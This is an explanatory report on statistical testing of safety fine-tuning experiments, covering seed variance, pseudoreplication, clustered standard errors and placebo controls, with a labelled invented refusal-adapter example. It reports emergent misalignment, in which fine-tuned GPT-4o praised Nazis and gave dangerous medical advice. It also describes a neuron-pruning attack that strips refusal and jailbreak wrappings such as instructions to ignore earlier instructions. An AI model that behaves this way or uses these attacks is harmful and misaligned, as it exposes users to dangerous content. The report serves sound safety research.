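# Statistical testing of safety fine-tuning experiments: paired tests, multiple comparisons, effect sizes and ablation controls

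## The experiment and the statistical ideas it needs

Fine-tuning is the further training of an existing language model, usually on far less data than its original training used. Safety researchers use it to change how a model responds to dangerous requests. They often train several configurations, or arms, which differ in what the researchers trained or attached to the model. They then ask whether one arm behaves more safely than another, and which part of the training made it safer. Both questions need statistics because training the same configuration twice produces models that behave somewhat differently.

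In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned two small open models on general-purpose instructions that contained no safety-related questions. Every resulting model complied with more unsafe requests than the model it started from, but two runs of the same recipe could score as far apart as 73% and 82% on the same benchmark. Someone comparing two recipes with one training run each could easily have mistaken a gap that size for a difference between the recipes.

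### Adapters

Many of these experiments leave the model's own weights alone and train a small add-on, an adapter. The usual method is LoRA (low-rank adaptation). A model stores what it has learned in large matrices of numbers. For each matrix W that the researchers choose to adapt, LoRA keeps W frozen and trains two thin matrices, B and A, whose product it adds:

W + s · BA

If W has d rows and k columns, then B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns, where r, the rank, is small. The number s is a fixed scaling factor. A square matrix with 4,096 rows holds about 16.8 million numbers; at rank 16, B and A together hold 131,072, less than 1% of that. In *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation*, Alderete, Betageri and colleagues (2026) adapted every attention and feed-forward matrix of a 400-million-parameter model at rank 16, training about 8.1 million parameters, roughly 2%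 of the total.

B starts at zero, so a new adapter changes nothing until training begins. Because W stays intact, researchers can remove an adapter to get the earlier model back, or train another adapter on top of it. With two adapters, R and X, the matrix in use is W plus R's product plus X's product. Their effects on behaviour don't necessarily add up in the same way, because X was trained with R already in place.

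### Why two runs of one recipe differ

A number called the seed fixes the random choices in a training run. In a LoRA run, as *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (Kirouane and Petrocheilos, 2026) describes it, the seed sets the starting values of A and the order of the training examples. A difference in either is enough to make two runs diverge. B starts at zero, so the first training step changes only B. That change depends on the random values in A, so two runs with different A matrices take different first steps. The order of the examples matters because each step starts from the weights that the previous steps produced.

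The meaning of "seed" varies between papers. In *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (2026), a study of how fine-tuning damages refusal, a new seed by default also selects new subsets of the training data and test prompts. The spread across its seeds therefore reflects chance in both training and the choice of data. Results can vary even when the seed is fixed. Islam (2026), in *AQLoRA*, found that repeated runs at one seed spread as widely as runs at different seeds. Graphics processors can add the same numbers in a different order each run, which can change the rounding error, and training can magnify these tiny differences. Islam had not turned on the slower settings that prevent them.

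*Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning* (2025) compared five seeds, including the popular 42, across two collections of language tasks and found that none was consistently better than the others.

Kirouane and Petrocheilos compare retraining with a changed seed to measuring one object twice to learn how precise the ruler is before claiming that two objects differ in length. They came to this idea only after spending weeks interpreting differences between recipes that turned out to be smaller than the difference between seeds.

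### Refusal and harmful compliance

To score safety, researchers send the model a fixed set of harmful prompts and classify the responses. The refusal rate is the share of prompts that the model declines, and the harmful-compliance rate is the share that it answers, so a lower compliance rate is safer. Fraser and colleagues report a rate of this kind, the percentage of 440 unsafe instructions that a model fulfils, as judged by a second language model.

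The two rates often do not add up to 100%, because a response can fail to refuse and still contain nothing harmful. Fraser and colleagues give an example in which a user asks for insults to use against a relative and the model produces a weak remark about the economy, which their judge counted as fulfilling the request. In *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, the refusal decision and a separate harm label disagreed on 9,653 of 91,090 responses, about one in ten. Anyone comparing two papers has to check which rate each one reports.

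A model that refuses every request has a harmful-compliance rate of zero but is useless. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025) therefore also tests its models on harmless requests that look harmful, and *Safety for Whom?* (2026) reports over-refusal alongside refusal and harmful compliance. The invented experiment below tracks only harmful compliance to keep the arithmetic short, but a real study would need to measure over-refusal too.

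### The statistical terms

The **null hypothesis** is the assumption being tested, usually that there is no effect. Suppose someone tests a coin by tossing it ten times and gets nine heads. The null hypothesis is that the coin is fair. In a safety experiment, it is usually that two configurations have the same underlying harmful-compliance rate.

The **p-value** is the probability of a result at least as far from expectation as the one observed, if the null hypothesis and every other assumption behind the calculation were true. Ten tosses of a fair coin have 1,024 equally likely sequences. Of these, 22 contain nine or more of one face, so the p-value for a nine-to-one split is 22/1,024, or about 0.021. Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016), in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, emphasize that the p-value depends on every assumption, not only the null hypothesis.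 A small p-value may mean that the null hypothesis is false, but it may also mean that the tosses influenced one another, or that somebody ran several analyses and reported only the one with the smallest p.

The **significance level** is a cut-off that researchers fix before they see the data, whereas the p-value is calculated from the data. If p is at or below the cut-off, they call the result statistically significant. The level is the long-run rate of false alarms they accept when the null hypothesis is true. Habit is a big reason the usual cut-off is 0.05. Wasserstein and Lazar, in *The ASA Statement on p-Values*, recall the statistician George Cobb's complaint that colleges teach it because journals use it, and that people use it because they were taught it in college.

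**Power** is the probability, before the study, that the test will reject the null hypothesis if a real effect of a stated size exists. With ten coin tosses, a test at the 0.05 level rejects fairness only when nine or ten show the same face. This happens 74% of the time for a coin that lands heads 90% of the time, but only about 5% of the time for one that lands heads 60% of the time, which is hardly more often than for a fair coin. So a non-significant result from ten tosses is weak evidence against a heavily loaded coin and practically no evidence against a slightly loaded one.

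A **confidence interval** gives the range of effect sizes that the test would not reject. Anthropic's *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024) recommends a simple 95% interval for test scores, which extends 1.96 standard errors to either side of the score. The standard error is the typical distance between a sample's average and the average over all the questions one might have asked. If a model answers 35 of 200 harmful prompts (17.5%), the standard error is √(0.175 × 0.825 / 200), or 2.7 percentage points, and the interval runs from 12.2% to 22.8%. Over many valid uses of this procedure, 95% of the intervals contain the true value, though any single interval either contains it or does not. This interval accounts only for chance variation in which prompts were chosen, not for how the result might change if the model were trained again.

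### What a p-value is not

Reading p = 0.021 as a 2.1% chance that the coin is fair is a common mistake called the inverse probability fallacy. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals* (Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 55 studies with more than 15,000 participants and found this mistake in every kind of group, including people with statistical training. One of those studies gave participants six false statements about a significant result, several of them versions of this fallacy, and found that 80.0% of the methodology instructors and 89.7% of the research psychologists accepted at least one of the six.

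This reading is wrong because the calculation assumes that the coin is fair, so it cannot also give the probability that it is. That probability depends on how common loaded coins are. If a drawer holds 990 fair coins and 10 that land heads 90% of the time, and each coin is tossed ten times, about 21 of the fair coins and 7 of the loaded ones will show nine or more of one face. All 28 have a p-value of 0.021 or less, but three quarters of them are fair. If the drawer instead held 500 coins of each kind, about 11 fair coins and 368 loaded ones would pass the same test, and only 3% of the coins that passed would be fair. Likewise, a significant result for a new safety method is less trustworthy in a field where almost no methods work than in one where half of them do.

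### The invented experiment

The experiment below is hypothetical, and its numbers are invented so that a reader can check each calculation by hand. Its design is fairly ordinary. For instance, *Beyond Creed* (2026) trained four versions of a safety adapter on each of three models, using the same harmful prompts and number of training steps for every version, and compared how often the resulting models refused.

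In this invented experiment, researchers start from a base model that answers 41.0% of 200 harmful prompts. They train a refusal adapter, R, which teaches the model to decline harmful requests. *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026) describes a real adapter of this kind, trained at rank 16 with a single seed on 80 harmful requests paired with short refusals and 80 harmless instructions paired with proper answers. The invented team trains R eight times, with seeds 1 to 8, and freezes each copy.

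On every copy they then train two further adapters, separately, so that neither is present while the other learns.

- X learns from disguised harmful requests, which it should refuse, mixed with harmless look-alikes, which it should answer. A disguised request keeps its harmful aim and changes its wrapping. *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (2026) lists role-play, hypothetical scenarios and instructions to ignore earlier instructions among the usual wrappings.
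- P is a placebo. It learns from the same prompts, with as many refusals and as many answers as X, but the team has shuffled which prompt gets which. A disguised harmful request is no likelier to carry a refusal than a harmless one, so P gets the extra training without the lesson.

All arms use the same 200 prompts, so each prompt accounts for half a percentage point of an arm's harmful-compliance rate. The table gives these rates in per cent.

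| Seed | R alone | R+P | R+X |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17.5 | 17.0 | 12.0 |
| 2 | 15.0 | 13.0 | 9.5 |
| 3 | 18.5 | 15.5 | 14.0 |
| 4 | 15.5 | 18.0 | 11.0 |
| 5 | 12.0 | 10.5 | 8.5 |
| 6 | 16.5 | 20.5 | 13.0 |
| 7 | 13.0 | 9.5 | 10.5 |
| 8 | 19.5 | 18.5 | 12.5 |
| Mean | 15.94 | 15.31 | 11.38 |

The three numbers in each row share one copy of R. The base model has no row because the team did not train it and it has no seed. Its only figure is 41.0%.

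This report uses four comparisons, or contrasts, repeatedly. Each difference below is the first arm's mean rate minus the second's, calculated from unrounded means. A positive difference means that the second arm answered fewer harmful prompts.

| Contrast | Arms | Difference in points | What changes between the arms |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) | base against R+X | 29.63 | everything the team trained |
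| (b) | R alone against R+X | 4.56 | the presence of X |
| (c) | R+P against R+X | 3.94 | which prompts the extra adapter learned to refuse |
| (d) | R alone against R+P | 0.63 | the presence of the placebo |

R+X scores below R alone at every seed. It also scores below the placebo, R+P, except at seed 7, where R+X answered 10.5% of the prompts and R+P answered 9.5%. A team that ran only seed 7 would have concluded that shuffled decisions work better than correct ones.

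Any conclusion about X depends on several statistical questions. The first is whether the table holds eight observations (the seeds), 200 (the prompts) or 4,800 (the graded responses behind the 24 rates). We also need to know which of the four contrasts tests whether X's examples are responsible for the drop, which test suits eight rows of numbers, and how running it four times changes the risk of a false positive. Two further questions are whether eight seeds would have been enough to detect an effect half as large as the one observed, and whether a drop of four points is a lot. The gap in contrast (d) is small, but this could mean either that the placebo is inert or that the experiment is too coarse to tell. Finally, if X does lower the rate, we have to decide how much of the drop must vanish without X's specific content for X to count as load-bearing.

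## What counts as one observation

Before running any tests, the team in the invented experiment has to decide how many independent observations its 4,800 graded responses contain, because a larger count produces a smaller standard error. The unit of analysis is whatever counts as one independent observation. The right unit depends on what the team wants to claim.

### The levels of data

To get a safety score, a researcher trains a model, sends it a prompt in one or more wordings, samples one or more answers to each wording, and has a judge, usually another language model, evaluate each answer. Every step can add random variation, and collecting more data at one step mostly reduces the uncertainty from that step.

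| Level | One unit | What many units support |
|---|---|---|
| Training run | one copy of R, with its own X and P | a claim about the recipe, applied to this base model |
| Prompt | one harmful request | a claim about this checkpoint on similar requests |
| Paraphrase | one wording of the request | a claim about the request, however a user words it |
| Sampled answer | one response to that wording | the checkpoint's average behaviour on that wording |
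| Judge verdict | one grading of that response | the average grade from this judge, or from similar judges |

A checkpoint is one saved set of trained weights. In *The MultiBERTs*, Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021) distinguish claims about a checkpoint from claims about the procedure that produced it. They trained the language model BERT 25 times from scratch so that researchers could make claims about the procedure. Testing one checkpoint on 10,000 prompts would measure that checkpoint very precisely, but it would not show whether another run of the same procedure would produce a model that behaves the same way. A company deciding whether to release a checkpoint may need only a claim about that checkpoint. A paper that recommends a training method needs several runs because it is making a claim about the procedure.

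Prompts can also be treated as a sample from a wider population. *New Report* (2026), from the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes benchmark accuracy (performance on the questions in the test) from generalized accuracy (performance across the wider population of similar questions). The confidence intervals for generalized accuracy are wider, and two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. For harmful prompts, the wider population is rather vague, and nobody draws test prompts at random from a list of all harmful requests, whereas seeds 1 to 8 are about as good as a random draw of seeds.

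### How much each level varies

Fraser and colleagues used five seeds for every combination of their two base models and two datasets. The gap between 73% and 82% came from Meta's Llama-3.2-1B after four passes through Dolly, a public instruction dataset. This was the most extreme case they found, so it overstates the usual difference between seeds. They sampled the answers at temperature 0.7, which means each word was chosen partly at random, so the gap reflects chance variation in the answers as well as differences between the trained models. When they ran the benchmark five times on one unchanged checkpoint, the scores varied enough that chance in a single evaluation could have changed a researcher's conclusion.

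Teke (2026), in *ufakzeka-1*, reports a similar problem with a small Turkish chat model. Three seeds of one recipe scored 75.2, 80.2 and 81.2 for helpfulness, which covers most of the 75 to 82 range of the last fourteen checkpoints across every recipe. This is one developer's account of a model with 151 million parameters, and scores may vary less between seeds in larger models. Bui, Savova and Wang (2025), in *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds*, found that changing the seed altered individual predictions as well as overall scores, so two runs that both answer 15% of harmful prompts may answer different ones.

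A larger study, *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026), compared the effects of the safety-training seed and the pretraining seed. It used 25 pretraining datasets, three base models per dataset, and two separate safety-training runs per base model, identical except for the seed, for a total of 150 models. The pretraining data accounted for 49% of the variance in how often the models failed to refuse, the base model within each dataset for 32%, and the safety-training seed for 19% (interval 11% to 37%). Two models from the same base also tended to fail on the same prompts. Their per-prompt failure rates correlated at 0.984, compared with 0.811 for models with different pretraining seeds.

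All eight runs in the invented experiment start from one base model, so they sample only the variation that fine-tuning adds. They can support a claim about the recipe on that base model, but not about how much the effect would change on another. The 19% share may not apply to LoRA runs, because Chang and colleagues' safety-training seeds changed only the order of the examples, while a new seed in a LoRA run also changes the starting values of A.

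Even a single fixed checkpoint can answer the same prompt differently each time. Larsen (2026), in *The Instability of Safety*, sent 876 harmful prompts to four models, using five sampling seeds at each of four temperatures. A sampling seed fixes the random choices made in generating an answer, not those made in training. A judge labelled every answer as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of the prompts received more than one label across the 20 attempts. At temperature zero, 5% to 12% changed label, and at temperature 1.0 about 13% to 24% did.

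These percentages make the problem look worse than it is for an average rate, because a prompt counts as changed if even one of its 20 labels differs from the rest. For one of the models, a single answer agreed with the majority of the 20 about 92.5% of the time. The three-way labelling also raises the percentages. When Larsen merged partial compliance with refusal, the average share of changing prompts fell from 24.9% to 11.4%.

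Some of those changes came from the judge. Larsen isolated them by looking at prompts where a model produced exactly the same text five times at temperature zero, so any change of label must have come from the judge. The judge gave mixed labels on 1 of 643 such prompts for a Llama model and on 9 of 154 for a Qwen model. Two different judges agreed on the label for 89.1% of 35,005 answers. Their Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance on a scale where 1 is perfect, was only 0.62, because most answers were plain refusals, which are easy to agree on.

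Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, found that the judge had a larger effect. He used three judges to grade 141 responses to safety prompts and estimated the sources of uncertainty in the average rating. Differences between the judges accounted for 43.8% of the variance, and disagreements over particular responses accounted for another 16.7%. Using the same judge for both arms reduces the effect on their comparison, because uniform strictness largely cancels out. But if X taught the model an unusual style of refusal that the judge mistakes for compliance, that error would affect only one arm.

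Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, splits the variation in a different way. Data noise comes from which questions happen to be in the test, and prediction noise comes from a model giving different answers to the same question. If pᵢ is the probability that a model answers harmful prompt i, and p̄ is the average of these probabilities over N prompts, then

p̄(1 − p̄) = (1/N) Σ (pᵢ − p̄)² + (1/N) Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)

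total variance = data variance + prediction variance

Suppose one model always answers 35 of the 200 prompts and always refuses the rest, while another answers each prompt with probability 17.5%. With one answer per prompt, both have an expected rate of 17.5% and a standard error of 2.7 points. Sampling many answers per prompt would remove nearly all of the second model's uncertainty but none of the first's, which comes entirely from the choice of prompts (data noise).

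When Wang compared pairs of models on 500 mathematics problems, sampling about 1,000 answers to each, the prediction noise was around twice the data noise. It was about six times the data noise when Wang compared two training runs from the same checkpoint on a programming benchmark. Refusals could well behave differently, since most of Larsen's prompts never changed label. On another programming test, Wang found that lowering the temperature made data noise the larger of the two, while total noise stayed about the same.

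Repeating a test on the same questions cannot reveal data noise, the variation that comes from which questions were chosen. Wang gives the example of two models that can answer only the questions that leaked into their training data. For each model, about half of a 100-question test leaked at random. If slightly more questions leaked to one model, it will score higher on every repetition but would have no advantage on new questions. A refusal adapter could look better than another for the same reason if its training examples happened to resemble more of the test prompts.

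### Pseudoreplication

The difference between R+P and R+X in contrast (c) is 3.94 points. Suppose the two arms disagree on about 18 of the 200 prompts (9%) in every run. At seed 1, for example, R+P might answer 14 prompts that R+X refuses and refuse 4 that R+X answers, for a net difference of 10 prompts, or 5.0 points.

Give each prompt in each run a score of +1 if only R+P answered it, −1 if only R+X did, and 0 if the arms agreed. There are 8 × 200 = 1,600 scores, with an average of 0.0394. The average squared score is 0.09, because every disagreement contributes 1 whichever way it goes, so the variance is 0.09 − 0.0394² = 0.0884. If all the scores were independent, the standard error would be

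√(0.0884 / 1,600) = 0.0074, or 0.74 points.

Now reduce each run to a single difference. From seed 1 to seed 8 these are 5.0, 3.5, 1.5, 7.0, 2.0, 7.5, −1.0 and 6.0 points. Their standard deviation is 2.97, and the standard error of their mean is

2.97 / √8 = 1.05 points.

Both calculations use the same responses, but pooling makes the standard error about 30% too small for a claim about the recipe, so the mean difference appears to be 5.3 standard errors from zero instead of 3.75.

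The ecologist Stuart Hurlbert called this mistake pseudoreplication. *GYROval* (2026), a study of how to measure cultural values in language models, explains the term as pooling repeated measurements of one experimental unit as though they were independent replicates. The team trained X eight times. All 200 responses at seed 6 came from the same weights, so anything unusual about that run could have shifted many of them together. With 100,000 prompts per run, the pooled standard error would fall to about 0.03 points, but the team would still have observed only eight runs of the recipe.

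A formula from survey sampling, the design effect, gives the factor by which clustering multiplies the variance:

design effect = 1 + ρ(n − 1)

Here n is the number of observations in each cluster and ρ is the correlation between two observations from the same cluster. In the example, the variance from the eight runs is about twice the pooled variance. With 200 prompts per run, a ρ of only about 0.005 is enough to produce this difference, and it reduces the 1,600 scores to the equivalent of about 800 independent ones.

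A small ρ is also not enough reason to ignore the clusters. *GYROval* cites Abadie and colleagues, who argue that whether to cluster depends on how researchers sampled the data and assigned the treatment, and that correlation within clusters is not enough to decide this. In the invented experiment, the treatment is the training of X or P, which is applied to a whole model rather than to individual prompts.

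### Remedies

The simplest remedy is to average everything to one number per unit, as in the calculation that gave 1.05. Lin (2025), in *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, recommends this when the claim is about the cluster-level summary. For the invented experiment, that means one paired difference per seed. Averaging loses very little here because every run has the same 200 prompts.

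The same approach works at lower levels. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), a study of how narrow fine-tuning can cause broad misbehaviour, treats a prompt, its paraphrases and all the answers to them as one unit, so 195 rows of one measurement become 75 units. This choice can change the estimate as well as its standard error. One contrast in the study differed by about 3% between the two ways of counting, presumably because prompts with more paraphrases get more weight when every row counts equally. The rule is easy to break, and the study's appendix lists one set of tests that still used the 195 rows.

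If researchers sample several answers to each prompt, they should average those first. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) shows that when the prompts' probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, two answers per prompt cut the variance of the average score by a third and four cut it by half. No number of answers can cut it by more than two thirds, because the rest comes from which prompts were sampled. Extra training runs can have a similar limit. If the team trained X five times on the seed-1 copy of R, it would learn more about that copy but still have only one copy of R. Sellam and colleagues recommend averaging over repeated runs on the same copy.

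**Clustered standard errors** keep every observation and correct the calculation. Let d be the paired score for prompt i in cluster c, d̄ the overall average and n the total number of scores. Miller's formula for comparing two models is then equivalent to

SE = (1/n) √[ Σ_c ( Σ_i (d_ic − d̄) )² ]

A clustered standard error adds up the deviations within each cluster before squaring the sum. It is close to the ordinary standard error when the deviations are unrelated and mostly cancel, but grows when they tend to share a sign, because the sum is then large. Miller applied clustering to individual models' scores on a reading test in which many questions share a passage, and the standard error rose from 0.44 to 1.34 points. On a mathematics test that translates each question into several languages, which is much like paraphrasing it, the clustered standard error was 1.88 times the unclustered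 one.

With the eight runs as clusters, the formula gives 0.98 points for contrast (c), slightly less than 1.05, because it in effect divides by eight where the usual standard deviation divides by seven. The difference matters with so few clusters. *GYROval* cites about 50 clusters as the usual minimum and warns that with 11 to 20, a test at the 5% level can give false positives 8% to 12% of the time. Hardly any fine-tuning study has 50 runs, so clustered standard errors are better suited to groups of related prompts than to seeds.

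Another remedy is the **cluster bootstrap**. The team draws eight seeds at random from its eight, allowing repeats, and keeps all 200 prompts of each drawn seed together. It recalculates the mean difference, repeats this thousands of times and takes the standard deviation of the results as the standard error. For contrast (c), this also gives a standard error of about 0.98, with the same weakness. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) resamples whole questions in the same way, so that paraphrases of one question stay together.

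Sellam and colleagues extended the bootstrap to resample seeds and test examples together. They compared two ways of using text with swapped gender pronouns to reduce gender bias in BERT, with 25 runs of each and a test covering 60 occupations. For the difference in bias, resampling only the seeds gave p = 0.005, resampling only the occupations gave p = 0.053, and resampling both gave p = 0.132. So the difference looked convincing for new runs on the same 60 occupations, but the evidence was much weaker for new runs on new occupations.

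A **mixed-effects model** estimates the variation at several levels in one equation. For contrast (c) it could be

d_ij = δ + r_i + p_j + e_ij

where δ is the average difference between the arms, r_i is how far run i departs from it, p_j is how far prompt j departs from it in every run, and e_ij is what remains, including chance in the sampled answer and the verdict. NIST recommends considering a version for right-or-wrong scores, the generalized linear mixed model. It can give more precise estimates than simple averages, at the cost of more assumptions about the data.

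A mixed-effects model fitted to the separate answers in each arm must let the effect of X vary from run to run. If only the overall compliance rate can vary, the model treats the effect of X as identical in every run, which reintroduces pseudoreplication.

In teaching slides, Riezler and Hagmann use mixed models to analyze a machine-translation experiment that compared a baseline with two kinds of fine-tuning on human feedback. With three seeds per fine-tuned system, all three pairwise differences on very long sentences were significant, with p-values from 0.025 down to less than 0.0000001. They then trained 768 versions for each kind of fine-tuning, varying the learning rate and other settings as well as the seed, and every p-value rose above 0.05. Much of the extra variation came from deliberately changing the settings, so the second analysis tests whether the advantage holds across a wide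 range of them. A researcher who only wants to know whether fine-tuning works with one fixed group of settings needs to vary only the seed.

### What more runs and more prompts change

In the mixed-effects equation, each source of variation has its own variance. With S runs, N prompts and every run tested on the same prompts, the variance of the mean difference is

Var(d̄) = σ²_run / S + σ²_prompt / N + σ²_rest / (S × N)

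Messing uses a longer formula of this type that divides the variance into separate terms. The run term shrinks only with more runs, the prompt term shrinks only with more prompts, and the remainder shrinks with more of either.

Suppose that for contrast (c) the variances, in squared percentage points, are 5.3 for runs, 180 for prompts and 700 for the rest. These values are invented, but they fit the earlier calculations. The eight run-level differences should have a variance of 5.3 + 700/200 = 8.8, or a standard deviation of 2.97 points. The three variances add up to about 885, or 0.0885 on a 0-to-1 scale, which is close to the earlier 0.0884 for a single score. With eight runs and 200 prompts, the run term is 5.3/8 = 0.66, the prompt term is 180/200 = 0.90 and the remainder is 700/1,600 = 0.44.

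| Claim about | Terms that count | Standard error in points |
|---|---|---|
| new runs, these 200 prompts | run + rest | 1.05 |
| these eight runs, new prompts | prompt + rest | 1.16 |
| new runs, new prompts | all three | 1.41 |

The 1.05 calculated from the eight differences therefore supports a claim about the recipe on these 200 prompts. It leaves out the prompt term because all eight runs used the same prompts. If the set happened to favour X, it raised every difference by the same amount, which would not change the spread between runs. To estimate the prompt term, the team needs the prompt-by-prompt results, which are not in the table of 24 rates.

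For the broadest claim, doubling the runs to 16 would lower the standard error from 1.41 to 1.20 points, and doubling the prompts to 400 would lower it to 1.15. Adding only runs or only prompts cannot bring it to zero. The standard error would still be 0.81 points with eight runs and unlimited prompts, and 0.95 with 200 prompts and unlimited runs. If a team trained only once, its standard error would be at least 2.3 points, more than half the size of the effect, however many prompts it used.

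This formula has no term for the judge because the invented team used only one. In Messing's simulations, intervals that left out the effects of judge choice and prompt wording contained the true value less often as the number of test items grew, because the intervals narrowed while the error from those choices stayed the same size.

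## Designing the control for an adapter

More runs and more prompts make the difference between two arms more precise, but they do not show what caused it. In contrast (b), R+X answers 4.56 points fewer harmful prompts than R alone. The obvious explanation is that X learned to recognise disguised requests, but adding X changed several other things at the same time:

- The model went through more training steps.
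- It gained extra trained parameters.
- It saw a new set of prompts in a particular format.
- It practised a particular mix of responses, with a certain share of refusals and a certain average length.
- It learned which of those prompts to refuse.

Only the last of these is the lesson being tested, and any of the others could lower the harmful-compliance rate without it. A model trained to refuse hundreds of randomly chosen prompts may simply refuse more often. İşcan (2026), in *Form, Not Content?*, tested whether small code models can learn from reports of their own errors, and points out that comparing an adapter with no adapter varies both the adapter's presence and its content at once.

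The placebo P allows the team to divide the drop. Before rounding:

4.5625 = 0.6250 + 3.9375

(b) = (d) + (c)

Contrast (d) measures the effect of everything P shares with X, and contrast (c) measures the effect of pairing the refusals with the right prompts. A different placebo would split the same 4.56 points differently, so the choice of control determines what the team can conclude about X.

### The kinds of control

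| Control arm | What matches the full version | What still differs |
|---|---|---|
| Adapter switched off | the base model and R | everything that training X added |
| Retraining without the component | the rest of the recipe | the component, and whatever the other parts learn in its place |
| Equal adapter, neutral data | rank and number of training steps | prompts, format, mix of responses and lesson |
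| Same prompts, benign completions | prompts, rank and number of steps | the completions, often including their length and style |
| Permuted targets | prompts, the overall mix of targets, rank and number of steps | which target goes with which prompt |
| Random components | how many components the researchers remove or change | which ones |

A completion is the response the model learns to give to a training prompt. A target is the part of the completion that the researchers want to test, such as the decision to refuse. P is a control with permuted targets, so it differs from X in fewer ways than a control trained on neutral data would.

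In *Addition by Subtraction* (2026), Dashtbani and Dmitrienko used two of these controls together to test their defence, ABS-Align. Attackers can remove much of a model's refusal behaviour by pruning a small share of its neurons (setting their weights to zero). ABS-Align prunes these safety-critical neurons step by step during fine-tuning, while training the model to keep refusing, and restores them at the end. To test this on Google's Gemma-2-2B-IT, Dashtbani and Dmitrienko ran a pruning attack and scored the most harmful response to each prompt from 0 (a refusal) to 1 (a specific and convincing harmful answer).

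| Version of the model | Average attack score |
|---|---|
| No defence | 0.71 |
| Same fine-tuning, no pruning | 0.52 |
| Same fine-tuning, equally many random neurons pruned | 0.50 |
| Full method | 0.23 |

The full method lowered the score by 0.48. Fine-tuning alone accounted for 0.19 of that and pruning random neurons added 0.02, so the remaining 0.27 depended on pruning the neurons identified as safety-critical. Without the fine-tuning-only and random-pruning controls, researchers might have credited the choice of neurons with the whole 0.48.

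The random neurons may differ from the safety-critical ones in ways other than their role in refusal. The method selects neurons whose activity differs most between matched harmful and harmless prompts, and some of these could be unusually active in general. Random neurons drawn from the same layers and a similar range of activity would be a closer match. Repeating the random draw several times would also show whether 0.50 is typical.

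### Switching off and retraining

Researchers switch an adapter off by removing the product of its matrices from the finished model's weights, which turns R+X back into R alone. This is an inference-time ablation, because it changes the model only when the model is used. In a training-time ablation, researchers rerun the recipe without the component, so the other parts can adjust to its absence.

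Deleting X after training and leaving X out of the recipe produce the same model, because the team froze R before training X, so X's training could not alter R. If the team retrained R instead of reusing the frozen copy, the result would also include the usual variation between runs. İşcan checked that detaching the adapter restored the base model by confirming that the outputs matched byte for byte.

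The same reasoning does not apply to R. Deleting R would leave X, an adapter trained to adjust a model that included R. Training X directly on the base model could produce quite a different adapter.

Adapters that train together can also give different answers under the two ablations. In a toy example, let r and x be the amounts of refusal that two adapters contribute, and let training minimise

(1 − r − x)²

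Both r and x start at zero and have the same gradient, so with equal learning rates they grow at the same pace until each reaches 0.5. Switching off x then removes half of the refusal, which makes x look important, but retraining without x lets r grow to 1, which makes x look unnecessary. The first ablation tests what the finished model relies on, and the second tests what the training recipe needs. If the researchers train r alone first and freeze it at 1, x has nothing left to learn and stays at 0, so neither ablation shows an effect.

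ABS-Align relies on a similar difference in a real network. Pruning the safety-critical neurons of a finished model removes much of its refusal behaviour, but pruning them gradually during training can let other neurons take over their role. Switching a component off after training therefore doesn't show that the training recipe would fail without it.

### Controls with the same prompts or the same domain

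Emergent misalignment is broad misbehaviour that appears after fine-tuning on a narrow task. Betley and colleagues discovered it when they fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o to write insecure code that users had not asked for. The model then praised Nazis and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code.

Any fine-tuning on code might have had this effect, so Betley and colleagues trained controls. One learned to write secure code, which kept the domain and format but changed the completions. Another learned to write insecure code, but the users in its training data asked for it for educational purposes, which changed the apparent intention behind the flawed code. Neither control became broadly misaligned in the original tests, which suggested that both the flaws and the context in which the model supplied them mattered.

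Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, built controls into a benchmark called EMERGE. They fine-tuned eight open-weight models on 13 datasets known to cause emergent misalignment. For 12 of the datasets, they also trained a control on the same prompts with aligned completions. They measured each model's shift as a fraction of the distance from its starting score to the worst possible score. The average shift was 0.233 for the misaligned datasets and −0.023 for the controls. On average, then, the prompts and the extra training explain almost none of the shift.

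However, benign completions can also change a model's behavior. On questions that test for deception, the controls moved by −0.114, meaning they became less deceptive than their base models. Models trained on the misaligned datasets moved by 0.429, so the gap is 0.543, and about a fifth of it comes from the controls improving. Experiments with this kind of control should report how far each arm moved from the base model as well as the gap between arms.

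Ministral-3-14B shifted by 0.275 after training on secure code, more than the average for the misaligned datasets, while none of the other 103 controls exceeded 0.090. Secure code is also the only control dataset that does not reuse the prompts of its misaligned counterpart. Domingues and colleagues suggest that training on code in general may explain part of the shift they measured for insecure code in this model. That cannot be the whole explanation, because the other seven models shifted much less after training on the same secure code. Ministral was also the model that the misaligned datasets shifted most. Each combination of model and dataset had only one training run, so the 0.275 could reflect a real weakness in Ministral or one unusual run.

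Domingues and colleagues say in their main text that each control shares a seed with its misaligned counterpart, but in an appendix they say the seeds differ. Even a shared seed would not rule out training randomness as the cause of a difference between the two models, because training on different completions soon pushes the weights apart, and Islam's runs varied even at a single seed.

### Permuted targets

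Cacioli (2026), in *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, trained Gemma 3 4B to state its confidence in its answers to trivia questions. For each of 2,000 training questions, Cacioli sampled ten answers from the model and converted the number of correct ones into a confidence target between 5% and 95%. Cacioli trained the control on the same questions and answers but shuffled the confidence targets across questions.

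The score was the probability that a correct answer carries a higher stated confidence than an incorrect one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. The original model scored 0.554, the model with real targets 0.774 and the model with shuffled targets 0.501. Both fine-tuned models were trained on the same format and the same mix of confidence numbers, so neither the format nor the mix can explain the improvement. But the result comes from a single seed and a second attempt, which Cacioli designed after the preregistered version failed.

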